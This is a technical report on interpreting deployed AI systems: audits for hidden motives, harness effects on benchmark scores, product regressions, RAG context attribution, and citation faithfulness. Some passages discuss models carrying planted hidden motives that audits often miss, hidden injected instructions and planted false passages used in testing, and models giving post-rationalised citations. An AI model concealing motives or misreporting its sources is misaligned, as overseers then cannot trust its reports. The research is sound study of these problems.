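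Others still want full understanding, including Cammarata, whose claims about neurons reopened the question in October 2026, and the researchers who split weights into parts. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued for continuing by asking whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. In this view, researchers who have to justify each project by its usefulness will miss the most important discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

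*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that look only at outputs, yet their developers still have to beat those methods. The work that survives is whatever does well in that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The paper's example is natural language autoencoders, which are unreliable as monitors because they can make up details, and explain little because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence.

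This is a fair description of the risk, but the other side has a good answer in the history of sparse autoencoders. The researchers who judged their work by understanding had no way to measure it, and spent months improving a metric that gave them very little information. Neither side has a good test of understanding. The closest is still to test predictions on new inputs, which both sides could do.

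### Finding a problem and ruling one out

An investigator who suspects a particular cause can test it. Turning the reward-model features on and off changed the recipe, which established their effect on it. That finding holds even if a different circuit also contributed.

To show that a model has no hidden motive, an investigator would have to rule out every motive on every input, including those nobody thought to try. Ablation tests don't help, because they start from a behaviour that someone has already seen. Redundancy makes the task harder, since a second path can produce the same behaviour after the investigator removes the first. ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it* reports that Tom McGrath of Goodfire makes the same point about the Jacobian lens. He says that something the lens doesn't show may still be there, and that an auditor wants more of a guarantee.

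Planted motives make it possible to put a rough number on this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit finds such a motive 15% of the time, as the agent with natural language autoencoders did at best. Suppose also that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

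An audit that caught 95% of hidden motives would reduce it to about 0.6%. But that figure would hold only if real motives were as easy to find as planted ones, and people choose what kind of motive to plant.

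## What does a deployed system put around the weights?

An audit for hidden motives examines a model by itself. In a product, software outside the weights file chooses which model answers, supplies most of its input text and may block its reply. The part of this software that assembles the context and runs the tools is called the harness.

### One request through a product

Suppose a customer asks an online shoe shop's assistant on 20 November, "Can I still return the boots I bought last month?"

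A router receives the question and picks a model. Companies use routers to send easy questions to a cheaper model, or to try a new version on part of their traffic, so two customers who ask the same thing may get answers from different weights.

The harness then builds the context. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes for every conversation. The shop's prompt gives today's date and requires the assistant to look up an order before discussing it. The harness then adds the earlier messages in the conversation and any notes the product saved from previous conversations, which companies usually call memory. It also searches the shop's documents for passages related to the question, finds the returns policy (30 days from delivery) and adds that. The context may now be several thousand tokens long, including the ten words the customer wrote.

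The model turns all this into probabilities, and the sampling software picks a token. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much chance enters into the choice. The software divides every logit by it before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

If "is" scores 2 points higher than "are", it is about 7 times as probable at a temperature of 1 and about 55 times as probable at 0.5. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software picks the highest-scoring token instead.

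In the shop, the model first writes a short text in an agreed format that names the order lookup tool and gives the customer's number. The model can't look anything up itself. When the harness recognises the format, it queries the shop's database, adds the result ("delivered 28 October") to the context and runs the model again. The model then writes that the customer has until 27 November. A filter, often a smaller model, checks the reply before the customer sees it.

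Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c_k$ for the context at the $k$-th call to the model, $y_k$ for what the model writes and $r_k$ for the result of the tool it asked for. Then

$$y_k \sim p(y \mid c_k;\, \theta), \qquad c_{k+1} = h(c_k,\, y_k,\, r_k)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the software draws $y_k$ from these probabilities, and $h$ is the harness's rule for building the next context. The loop ends when $y_k$ contains no tool call, which in the shop happens at $k = 2$. Training fixed $\theta$ but not $h$, the system prompt, the policy document or the database. If the search had returned an old policy with a 14-day limit, the same weights would probably have produced a reply telling the customer that it was too late.

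The simplest rule $h$ appends everything, so the context grows with each tool result. Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens and every step adds 3,000. The model processes 157,000 tokens on the 50th call and about 4.2 million over all 50 calls, nearly all of which it has processed before. To save work, the server keeps the activations for the unchanged beginning of the context, which is called prompt caching. Long contexts also run into the model's limit, so most harnesses do more than append. They may drop the oldest messages, or have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which is called compaction.

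Models become less reliable as their context grows, well before it reaches the limit. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) built 15 office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and a mailbox, and varied how much material surrounded the relevant facts while the task stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens to read and 34.0% with 128,000. In one failed run, an agent looking for certain products in a shop's catalogue fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the catalogue had more than 200. In another, the model read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

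### Same weights, different scores

Zeng and colleagues also kept the material at 128,000 tokens and changed the harness. The 34.0% score came from a plain loop that alternates between the model and its tools, which is about as close to calling the model directly as such tasks allow. The same model scored 26.7% inside Claude Agent, Anthropic's agent software. The researchers attribute the lower score to the software encouraging the model to hand work to subagents, which are extra copies of the model with their own contexts. On the course-website tasks, the model launched many subagents without giving them the tools to read the site. It then had to do the work itself in a context already full of useless reports, and it invented some of the quiz details.

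With 75 test cases, the drop from 34.0% to 26.7% amounts to five or six cases, which could be luck. Another addition, programmatic tool calling, changed the score much more. It lets the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps the intermediate output out of the context. Zeng and colleagues' version raised the score to 40.0%, and Anthropic's own version raised it to 49.3%, or 17 more cases than in Claude Agent. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how its version works, but Zeng and colleagues guess that it did better because it is closer to the setting in which Claude was trained.

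A harness feature that helps one model can harm another. When the harness reported after each tool call how much context was left, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 4.0%. So a harness has no fixed effect that one could subtract to find the score of the weights alone.

The largest published differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by acting. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to $h$. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once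 the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every step. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

The benchmark's organisers now run models in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The second, the provider adapter, uses the company's own features for retaining reasoning and shortening long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reported both results when that model came out in September 2026. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi) quotes the organisers' announcement for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and *ARC Prize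 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for a Google model.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness also affects how much other settings appear to matter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% when it reasoned a little before each move and 62.7% when it reasoned as much as possible. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. Someone who saw only the adapter results would conclude that the amount of reasoning hardly matters in these games.

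The choice of harness can even change which model ranks higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but on the standard harness Fable is ahead, at about 80% against 70.3%. The same list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, on the standard harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, with the adapter. On the standard harness GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

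The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3% on the public games with it. The 99.9% score required both the newer weights and the better memory.

People who run benchmarks disagree about which score to prefer. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, because those are what users get. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that comparing models fairly requires a shared setup without provider-specific features. But a shared setup can disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning, so removing it resembles setting an activation to zero in an ablation test. The score drops, partly because the model is in a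 situation that didn't occur in training.

### Products that change while the weights stay the same

Companies also change a product's harness while people are using it. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three separate causes, all in the software around the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the weights were not affected, and developers who called the same models directly through the API, the interface for programs, saw no change.

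On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to save money when users returned to sessions that had been idle for over an hour. By then the prompt cache had expired and the server would have to process the whole context again, so the harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn too. Anthropic says Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why", and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the beginning of the context, so the cache could not be reused, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits so fast.

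On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After more complaints, the engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, and one of these showed a 3% drop. For someone using Claude Opus 4.6, the product went through these stages:

| Dates in 2026 | What was different |
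|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort, and lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| 10–15 April | Nothing |
| 16–19 April | Length limits in the system prompt |

Two users could easily give contradictory reports, because one may never have left a session idle and the other may have raised the effort setting by hand. Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints from the usual ones, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

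Some prompt changes have had worse results than clumsy code. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, and promised to publish its prompts from then on. In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which for 16 hours had added outdated instructions to the context, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. The company said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is a fair account of what changed that week, but the weights still produced the remarks, and a model with different training might have answered the same instructions without praising Hitler.

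### When even the context is the same

The serving software, which runs the model on a company's hardware, can treat two requests with identical contexts differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs at this level that sometimes made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first was a routing error related to context window size, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting on some servers that caused errors during token generation. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

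Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. According to InfoQ (2025), each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The reports did not point to any single cause. A customer who sent the same text twice could reach two kinds of chip and get one good answer and one bad one.

Serving software also causes variation when nothing is broken. Thinking Machines, the company that traced differences at temperature zero to server load, asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally probable, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one the model chose. Each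 answer then continued from its own wording, and small differences could accumulate. When the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This kind of variation is mostly harmless to users, but it makes other changes harder to notice. Someone who suspects that a product has changed can't find out by repeating one old question, because the answer might have differed anyway. They would need to ask many questions and count how often the answers are good.

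### Readable code that few people can read

A harness is opaque in a very different way from the weights, because it consists of ordinary code and English sentences that anyone who has them can read. While investigating the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 to review the code change that had caused the lost reasoning, and gave it the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra never managed to describe the flaw that Goworek and colleagues had planted in a language model's weights.

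Most people don't have the code, though. If a harness runs on the company's servers, users see only their own messages and the replies. Claude Code runs partly on the user's computer, so a determined user can intercept the text it sends but can't see what the servers do with it afterwards. Some companies publish their system prompts, as xAI promised to after the May incident. A published prompt helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model receives that text and nothing else. Grok's July failure, for example, came from instructions that other code had added.

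Products also change often and with little warning. Anthropic did announce the lower default effort in a dialog inside Claude Code, and most users kept that default. Few companies would announce adding a line to a system prompt, and Anthropic's staff didn't expect the line they added to matter.

Having the code doesn't make a fault easy to find either, because causes combine. The lost-reasoning bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one of them a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid it from Anthropic's engineers, who took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so deleting one line at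 a time could have missed the problem, just as a greedy circuit search can miss two parts that cancel out.

### What the logs make possible

Deployed systems are arguably easier to explain than bare models in some ways, because every context is text that a company can store. If the shop's assistant gives a customer the wrong date, an engineer can open the record and see whether the database returned the wrong delivery day or the search found last year's policy. The engineer can then correct the document, rerun the request and see whether the answer changes. When Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt one by one, it was running an ablation test, as researchers do with neurons. But each line was a sentence that someone had written for a known reason, and the engineers could undo the damage by deleting the sentence that caused it.

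The record of an agent's run can also show how it went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays that showed the models' written reasoning beside each move. Both models had scored under 1%, but the scores alone give almost no indication of why they failed. OpenAI's engineers similarly found the two harmful settings by looking at what was in GPT-5.6 Sol's context when it got confused.

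But a log records what went into the model and what came out. It can show that the returns policy was in the context, but not whether the model used it or answered from something it had learned in training. In a run of hundreds of steps, the relevant entry may also be hard to find.

Logs can have gaps as well. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning passes from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and can replay every move, but it can't see all of $c_k$. With the standard harness, it can read all the notes that the model carries forward, but the model scores 37 points lower.

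### What open weights let an outsider inspect

People who download Kimi K3 have $\theta$ and the architecture. They can read every activation, ablate parts and repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do with a model available only through an API. They also control everything else in the formula. They choose the system prompt and the temperature, decide what $h$ keeps, and can use serving software that gives the same answer every time. Their copy doesn't change unless they change it, so they can check this year's result next year on the same weights.

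The file doesn't include the training data, so people may find a strange behaviour in it with no clue to where it came from. It also lacks the system prompt, documents, router and filters that a company adds when it builds an assistant on Kimi K3. The company may also have trained the weights further. Outsiders can send the same questions to the product and to their own copy of the model, but if the answers differ, the cause could be any of these changes or the serving software.

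A comparison like that can still narrow the search. If Claude's weights had been public in April 2026, a frustrated Claude Code user could have run Opus 4.6 without the harness, found it as good as before and concluded that the fault lay in the software around it. They could have learned the same thing by calling Anthropic's API. They would have needed the system prompt to discover that a 25-word limit caused the trouble.

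## Did an answer come from the weights or from the retrieved text?

When the shoe shop's assistant writes "30 days", the number may have come from the returns policy in its context or from the model's weights. Many shops allow 30 days, so the model could have learned the number in training.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's context. A company can use it to give a model facts that are private or newer than the training data, and readers can check the source. But the document collection often overlaps with the training data, in which case the model might have given the same answer without the retrieved passage.

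A passage can support an answer without having caused it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as finding the parts of the context that led a model to generate a statement, whether or not they support it. A passage can also cause an answer it doesn't support, as when a model misreads a sentence and gets the answer wrong.

### Taking a passage out

The most direct test is an ablation of text instead of neurons. Remove one passage, leave everything else alone, and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. With $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the context and $R$ for the answer, the leave-one-out score of passage $s_i$ is

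$$\text{score}_i = \ln p(R \mid C, Q) - \ln p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q)$$

The model doesn't write a new answer for this. It only computes how probable the old one is without the passage.

In an invented example, visitors ask a museum's assistant who restored the hall clock and who painted the Mona Lisa. For each question, the search finds one passage that states the answer in full. The restorer's name, Ines Falk, appears nowhere in the training data, while Leonardo's appears thousands of times.

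| Question | Probability of the answer without the passage | With the passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restored the hall clock? | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.86 |
| Who painted the Mona Lisa? | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The clock passage scores about 50 times as high as the Mona Lisa passage, though both are equally clear and both answers end up equally probable. The low score correctly indicates that the model didn't need the Mona Lisa passage, but the model may still have copied the name from it. If so, removing the passage would hardly affect the answer because the weights can also supply the name, just as one part of a network can compensate when researchers ablate another. A passage about the museum's café would also score near zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a redundant passage from an irrelevant one.

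Two passages can lower each other's scores in the same way. If the catalogue and a newsletter both name Ines Falk, removing just one leaves the probability of that answer near 0.95, so each gets a score of about zero.

### Cheaper estimates and what they cost

Leave-one-out needs an extra run of the model for every passage, or for every sentence to find which sentence mattered. Several other methods need fewer runs or handle repeated facts better.

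ContextCite removes about half of the sentences at random, records the probability $p$ of the original answer, and repeats this with other random halves. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it was missing, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. (These weights are part of the formula, not the language model.) The fitting procedure pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that an answer depends on only a few sentences. Because of this assumption, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The runs take about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, but they can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

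Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on contexts where an attacker had hidden instructions to the model, and the hidden text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. They warn that a linear formula may fail when many sentences repeat the same information. It can also miss indirect dependence. If an answer says that a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age follows from the birth year already stated in the answer, so the method may not give any sentence in the context a high score for it.

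*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one, instead of choosing at random. The method estimates how much each sentence contributes to the answer and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible set of contributions from these estimates, runs the model with only the sentences whose drawn value is positive, and updates the estimates. It worked with budgets of 20 to 60 runs, and needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods. With 40 runs per answer, in 78% of 200 cases its top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 68% for SHAP, an established method that averages a sentence's effect over many combinations. Pan and colleagues' method requires the probability of each token, which some commercial services don't provide.

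TracLLM, by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), finds the most influential passages in a long context by elimination. To find the top five of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group as a whole, keeps the best five and splits those in half. It repeats this until single passages are left, which takes six rounds of scoring. It scores a group by adding it to different combinations of the other groups and averaging only the largest gains, so a passage that matters only together with another one can still score well.

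Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on questions for which they had planted five passages supporting the same false answer in a large collection of real ones. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, received 50 retrieved passages per question.

| Method | Planted passages found | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 33 seconds |
| Each passage tried alone | 87% | 2 seconds |
| ContextCite, with 500 runs | 83% | 180 seconds |
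| TracLLM | 89% | 144 seconds |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 74% | 1 second |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one planted passage left four others in place. Trying each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time, but the test suited this method because each planted passage was generally enough by itself to produce the false answer. The method would do worse on a question that needs two facts, such as whether Alice is taller than Charlie when one passage compares Alice with Bob and another compares Bob with Charlie.

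Planted falsehoods also make the problem easier because the weights are unlikely to supply a false answer that researchers made up. The passages were the cause, as in the clock example. Success here doesn't show that a method would work on the Mona Lisa example.

### Swapping in a contradiction

Replacing a passage with one that contradicts it reveals more than removing it, because the weights and the text then support different answers. Suppose someone changes the museum's passage to say that Raphael painted the Mona Lisa, and gives it to two models that behaved identically when the passage was removed. These numbers are invented too.

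| Passage in the context | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Names Leonardo | Leonardo 0.95 | Leonardo 0.95 |
| None | Leonardo 0.88 | Leonardo 0.88 |
| Names Raphael | Raphael 0.90 | Leonardo 0.93 |

Leave-one-out gives the passage a score of 0.08 in both models. The swap shows that model A follows the passage when it conflicts with the answer from the weights, while model B does not. Model A will therefore pass errors in a company's documents on to users, and model B may never pass on corrections to them.

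The swap doesn't show where the original answer came from. When the passage named Leonardo, model A may have relied on the passage, the weights or both. The result also depends on how the researcher writes the contradiction. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a passage that calls something purple although the model's training supports green. The model's response varies with how authoritative the passage sounds.

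Instructions also affect whether a model follows the retrieved text. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, told four open models to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with what they had learned. Given the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo", the models nearly always answered "Tokyo". So a swap measures how a model treats a particular passage under a particular prompt, not a fixed preference for documents.

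### A test with known sources

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested whether attribution scores can separate what a model learned in training from what it reads in the context (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, July 2026). To control what the models learned, they fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions a context made up of three passages from that collection and three from texts the models had not been trained on.

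The researchers scored the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM. None of the methods was designed to identify the source of an answer, so they added a rule. Roughly, a high score meant that the passage had supplied the knowledge, and a low score meant that the weights already contained it. They measured accuracy on questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. All the methods were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and the best reached 52%.

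The near-chance results are less surprising than they seem, because the researchers chose questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Removing a passage may therefore have changed little, whichever collection it came from. The labels also record only where a passage came from, not what the model did with it. Still, the experiment shows that someone who sees only the scores can't use them to work out which passages repeat the training data.

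Fine-tuning also changed the rankings. Agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. The passages and questions were the same, so an attribution score depends on the model as well as the passage. If a company updates its model, earlier scores may no longer apply, even if its documents haven't changed.

### What a citation shows

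Many products put a number after a sentence to mark the passage it supposedly came from. The model usually writes this number as part of its answer, and no separate program has traced whether the passage produced the sentence.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on it. A model that answers "Berlin" from its weights and then finds a passage that mentions Berlin can produce a correct citation that isn't faithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

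Researchers took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG, appended each phrase to another passage, and asked the model the same question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered passage when it came from a random document, and 57% cited it when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, and added control runs without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary,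 although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

When the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for something else, it cited those passages 79 to 90% of the time. This doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited 100% of the time without them. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words account for the whole effect. The citation moved to these passages in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The 57% for Command R+ isn't directly comparable, because the model, prompt and counting method were all different.

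Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. One was three percentage points worse on the web pages, and the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. The agents received five fixed passages instead of searching as they normally do, so the result may not hold in normal use.

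These percentages measure how often a few planted words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Even when a citation doesn't move, the cited passage may have had no effect on the answer. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might be following its instructions when it cites that one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and haven't checked individual cases by hand.

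### How a model comes to write a citation

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) examines the computation behind the citation itself. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a document that either answered it or was about something else, and told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After the answer, the model could open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop, and they measured the difference between the two logits.

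They then copied activations from one run into the other and recorded how much of the difference came with them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here $d$ is the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop, in the run with the copied activations, the run with the irrelevant document or the run with the relevant document. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the tendency to cite.

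An important signal came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but the activations at that word differ because an attention layer can match it with an earlier "Uganda" in the document. Copying the activations at this word alone from one run to the other could restore or prevent the citation. Many attention heads in the middle layers contributed. Disrupting one head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single head could restore it.

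Multiplying the outputs of the parts that favoured citation by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Reducing the parts that citation depended on to 0.6 of their strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. So the researchers could change whether the model cited a document while keeping its answer almost the same. They conclude that citation relies heavily on shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document.

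That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. The irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so the comparison can't show whether the model matched the subject's name or checked that the document contained the answer. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have tested this directly. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't tell how much the two computations overlap. On questions that needed several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

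A displayed citation is therefore weak evidence of what caused the answer. It still helps a reader check a claim, because the passage either supports the claim or doesn't, whatever happened inside the model. But an engineer who wants to stop a wrong answer needs to know the cause, because correcting the cited document may change nothing if the answer came from the weights or another passage. The engineer can start by editing the cited passage and running the question again to see whether the answer changes.

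### Asking the model, and looking inside it

Another option is to ask the model where it got its answer. Afendulev and colleagues studied how models produce such reports by editing the cache, which stores the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens. They let a model answer a question, changed part of the cache, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

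After a model had answered "Tokyo", researchers deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an unrelated one. The model could quote the replacement when asked, but it still reported that the answer came from the document. None of these edits changed any report in any of the four models.

They then took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a document that named Paris and one with an unrelated document. They copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every word stayed the same, but in 100% of cases the model now gave the other run's report. So the report depends on something the model stored while answering, not on rereading the document.

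In the two smaller models, much of this stored information lies along particular directions. Copying only the components along those directions changed at least 97.9% of reports, while copying everything else changed at most 1.1%.

The directions also influence the answer. The researchers pushed the activations along them while each model was answering, with instructions that favoured the opposite source. One model switched from the document to its own knowledge in 71% of cases, and from its own knowledge to the document in 85%. The other model did so in 51% and 73% of cases.

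None of this shows that the reports are accurate. The stored signal may record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was there. The models reported "document" as the source of "Paris" when a document named Paris, but they would have answered "Paris" without it, so nobody can tell whether that report was right. The researchers also left out runs in which the model didn't give the expected answer and report.

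In May 2026 Yu, Xing and colleagues, in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, took a different approach that doesn't rely on the model's own account. They ran nine model variants from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with and without a passage in the context, and recorded the hidden state $h$ (the residual stream) at the last token. For each of 10 to 23 layers they reduced the difference to one number,

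$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell$$

where $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most. A simple classifier then used the numbers to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

The classifier's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model, where 0.5 would be guessing. Methods that used only the probabilities of the passage's own tokens got 0.55 to 0.60. Adding features from the model's outputs to the classifier made almost no difference, so nearly all the useful information was internal. The results held up fairly well on three models when the two groups of passages covered similar topics.

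The main test used Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as training passages and text from after February 2018 as passages outside the training data. The classifier may therefore have picked up some differences between older and newer text, and matching the topics doesn't rule this out. The signal disappeared on another benchmark, MIMIR, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences in subject matter between its groups.

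Even a perfect version of this classifier would show only that a passage was in the model's training data. The model could still have taken the answer from the context, and Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't identify the source of an individual answer.

Reading a model's activations can reveal differences between runs that someone who saw only the question and answer could not detect. In the "Paris" experiment, two runs contained the same question and answer, but their activations differed in a way that changed what the model did next.

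To turn this into a reliable source detector, researchers would need examples where the source is known. Passages that contradict the weights provide them, because an answer of "Tokyo" must have come from the document and an answer of "Paris" from the weights. A probe could learn to use the activations to tell these cases apart. But people would want to use the probe when the document and the weights agree, and in those cases the answer can't show whether the probe is right.

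## When an agent misbehaves, how is the cause found?

The museum's assistant answered in one step, so a wrong answer could come only from the weights or from a context short enough to read. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it does something wrong, and every step adds text that later steps depend on. Suppose a company's agent handles supplier invoices and pays a fake one. The reason could be a wrong entry in that day's database lookup, a note the agent saved to memory three weeks earlier, or a line in the system prompt about clearing the queue quickly. An investigator can find all three in the log but can't tell from the log alone which of them led to the payment.

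### What many steps add

Suppose the lookup at step 4 wrongly listed the supplier as verified. At step 9 the agent copied "supplier verified" into its own notes, and at step 40 it paid. An engineer who deletes the lookup from the record and recomputes the probability of the payment at step 40 will find almost no change, because the note still contains the error. To measure the lookup's full effect, the engineer has to delete it and rerun the agent from step 5.

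The new run may then differ for reasons unrelated to the lookup, because the software samples at every step. If each step had a 99% chance of coming out the same, a run of 100 steps would repeat in full about 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Someone may also have corrected the database since the original run, and rerunning the agent with real tools could send the money again. Engineers therefore tend to simulate the tools and compare how often the bad action occurs across many reruns. Measuring a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 reruns.

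Memory further lengthens the time between cause and effect. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user preference that a system stores correctly and later overwrites with a wrong update. The failure appears only when someone asks about the preference, perhaps many conversations later, and a chronological log doesn't show which update produced the entry the model read.

### Two causes that need each other

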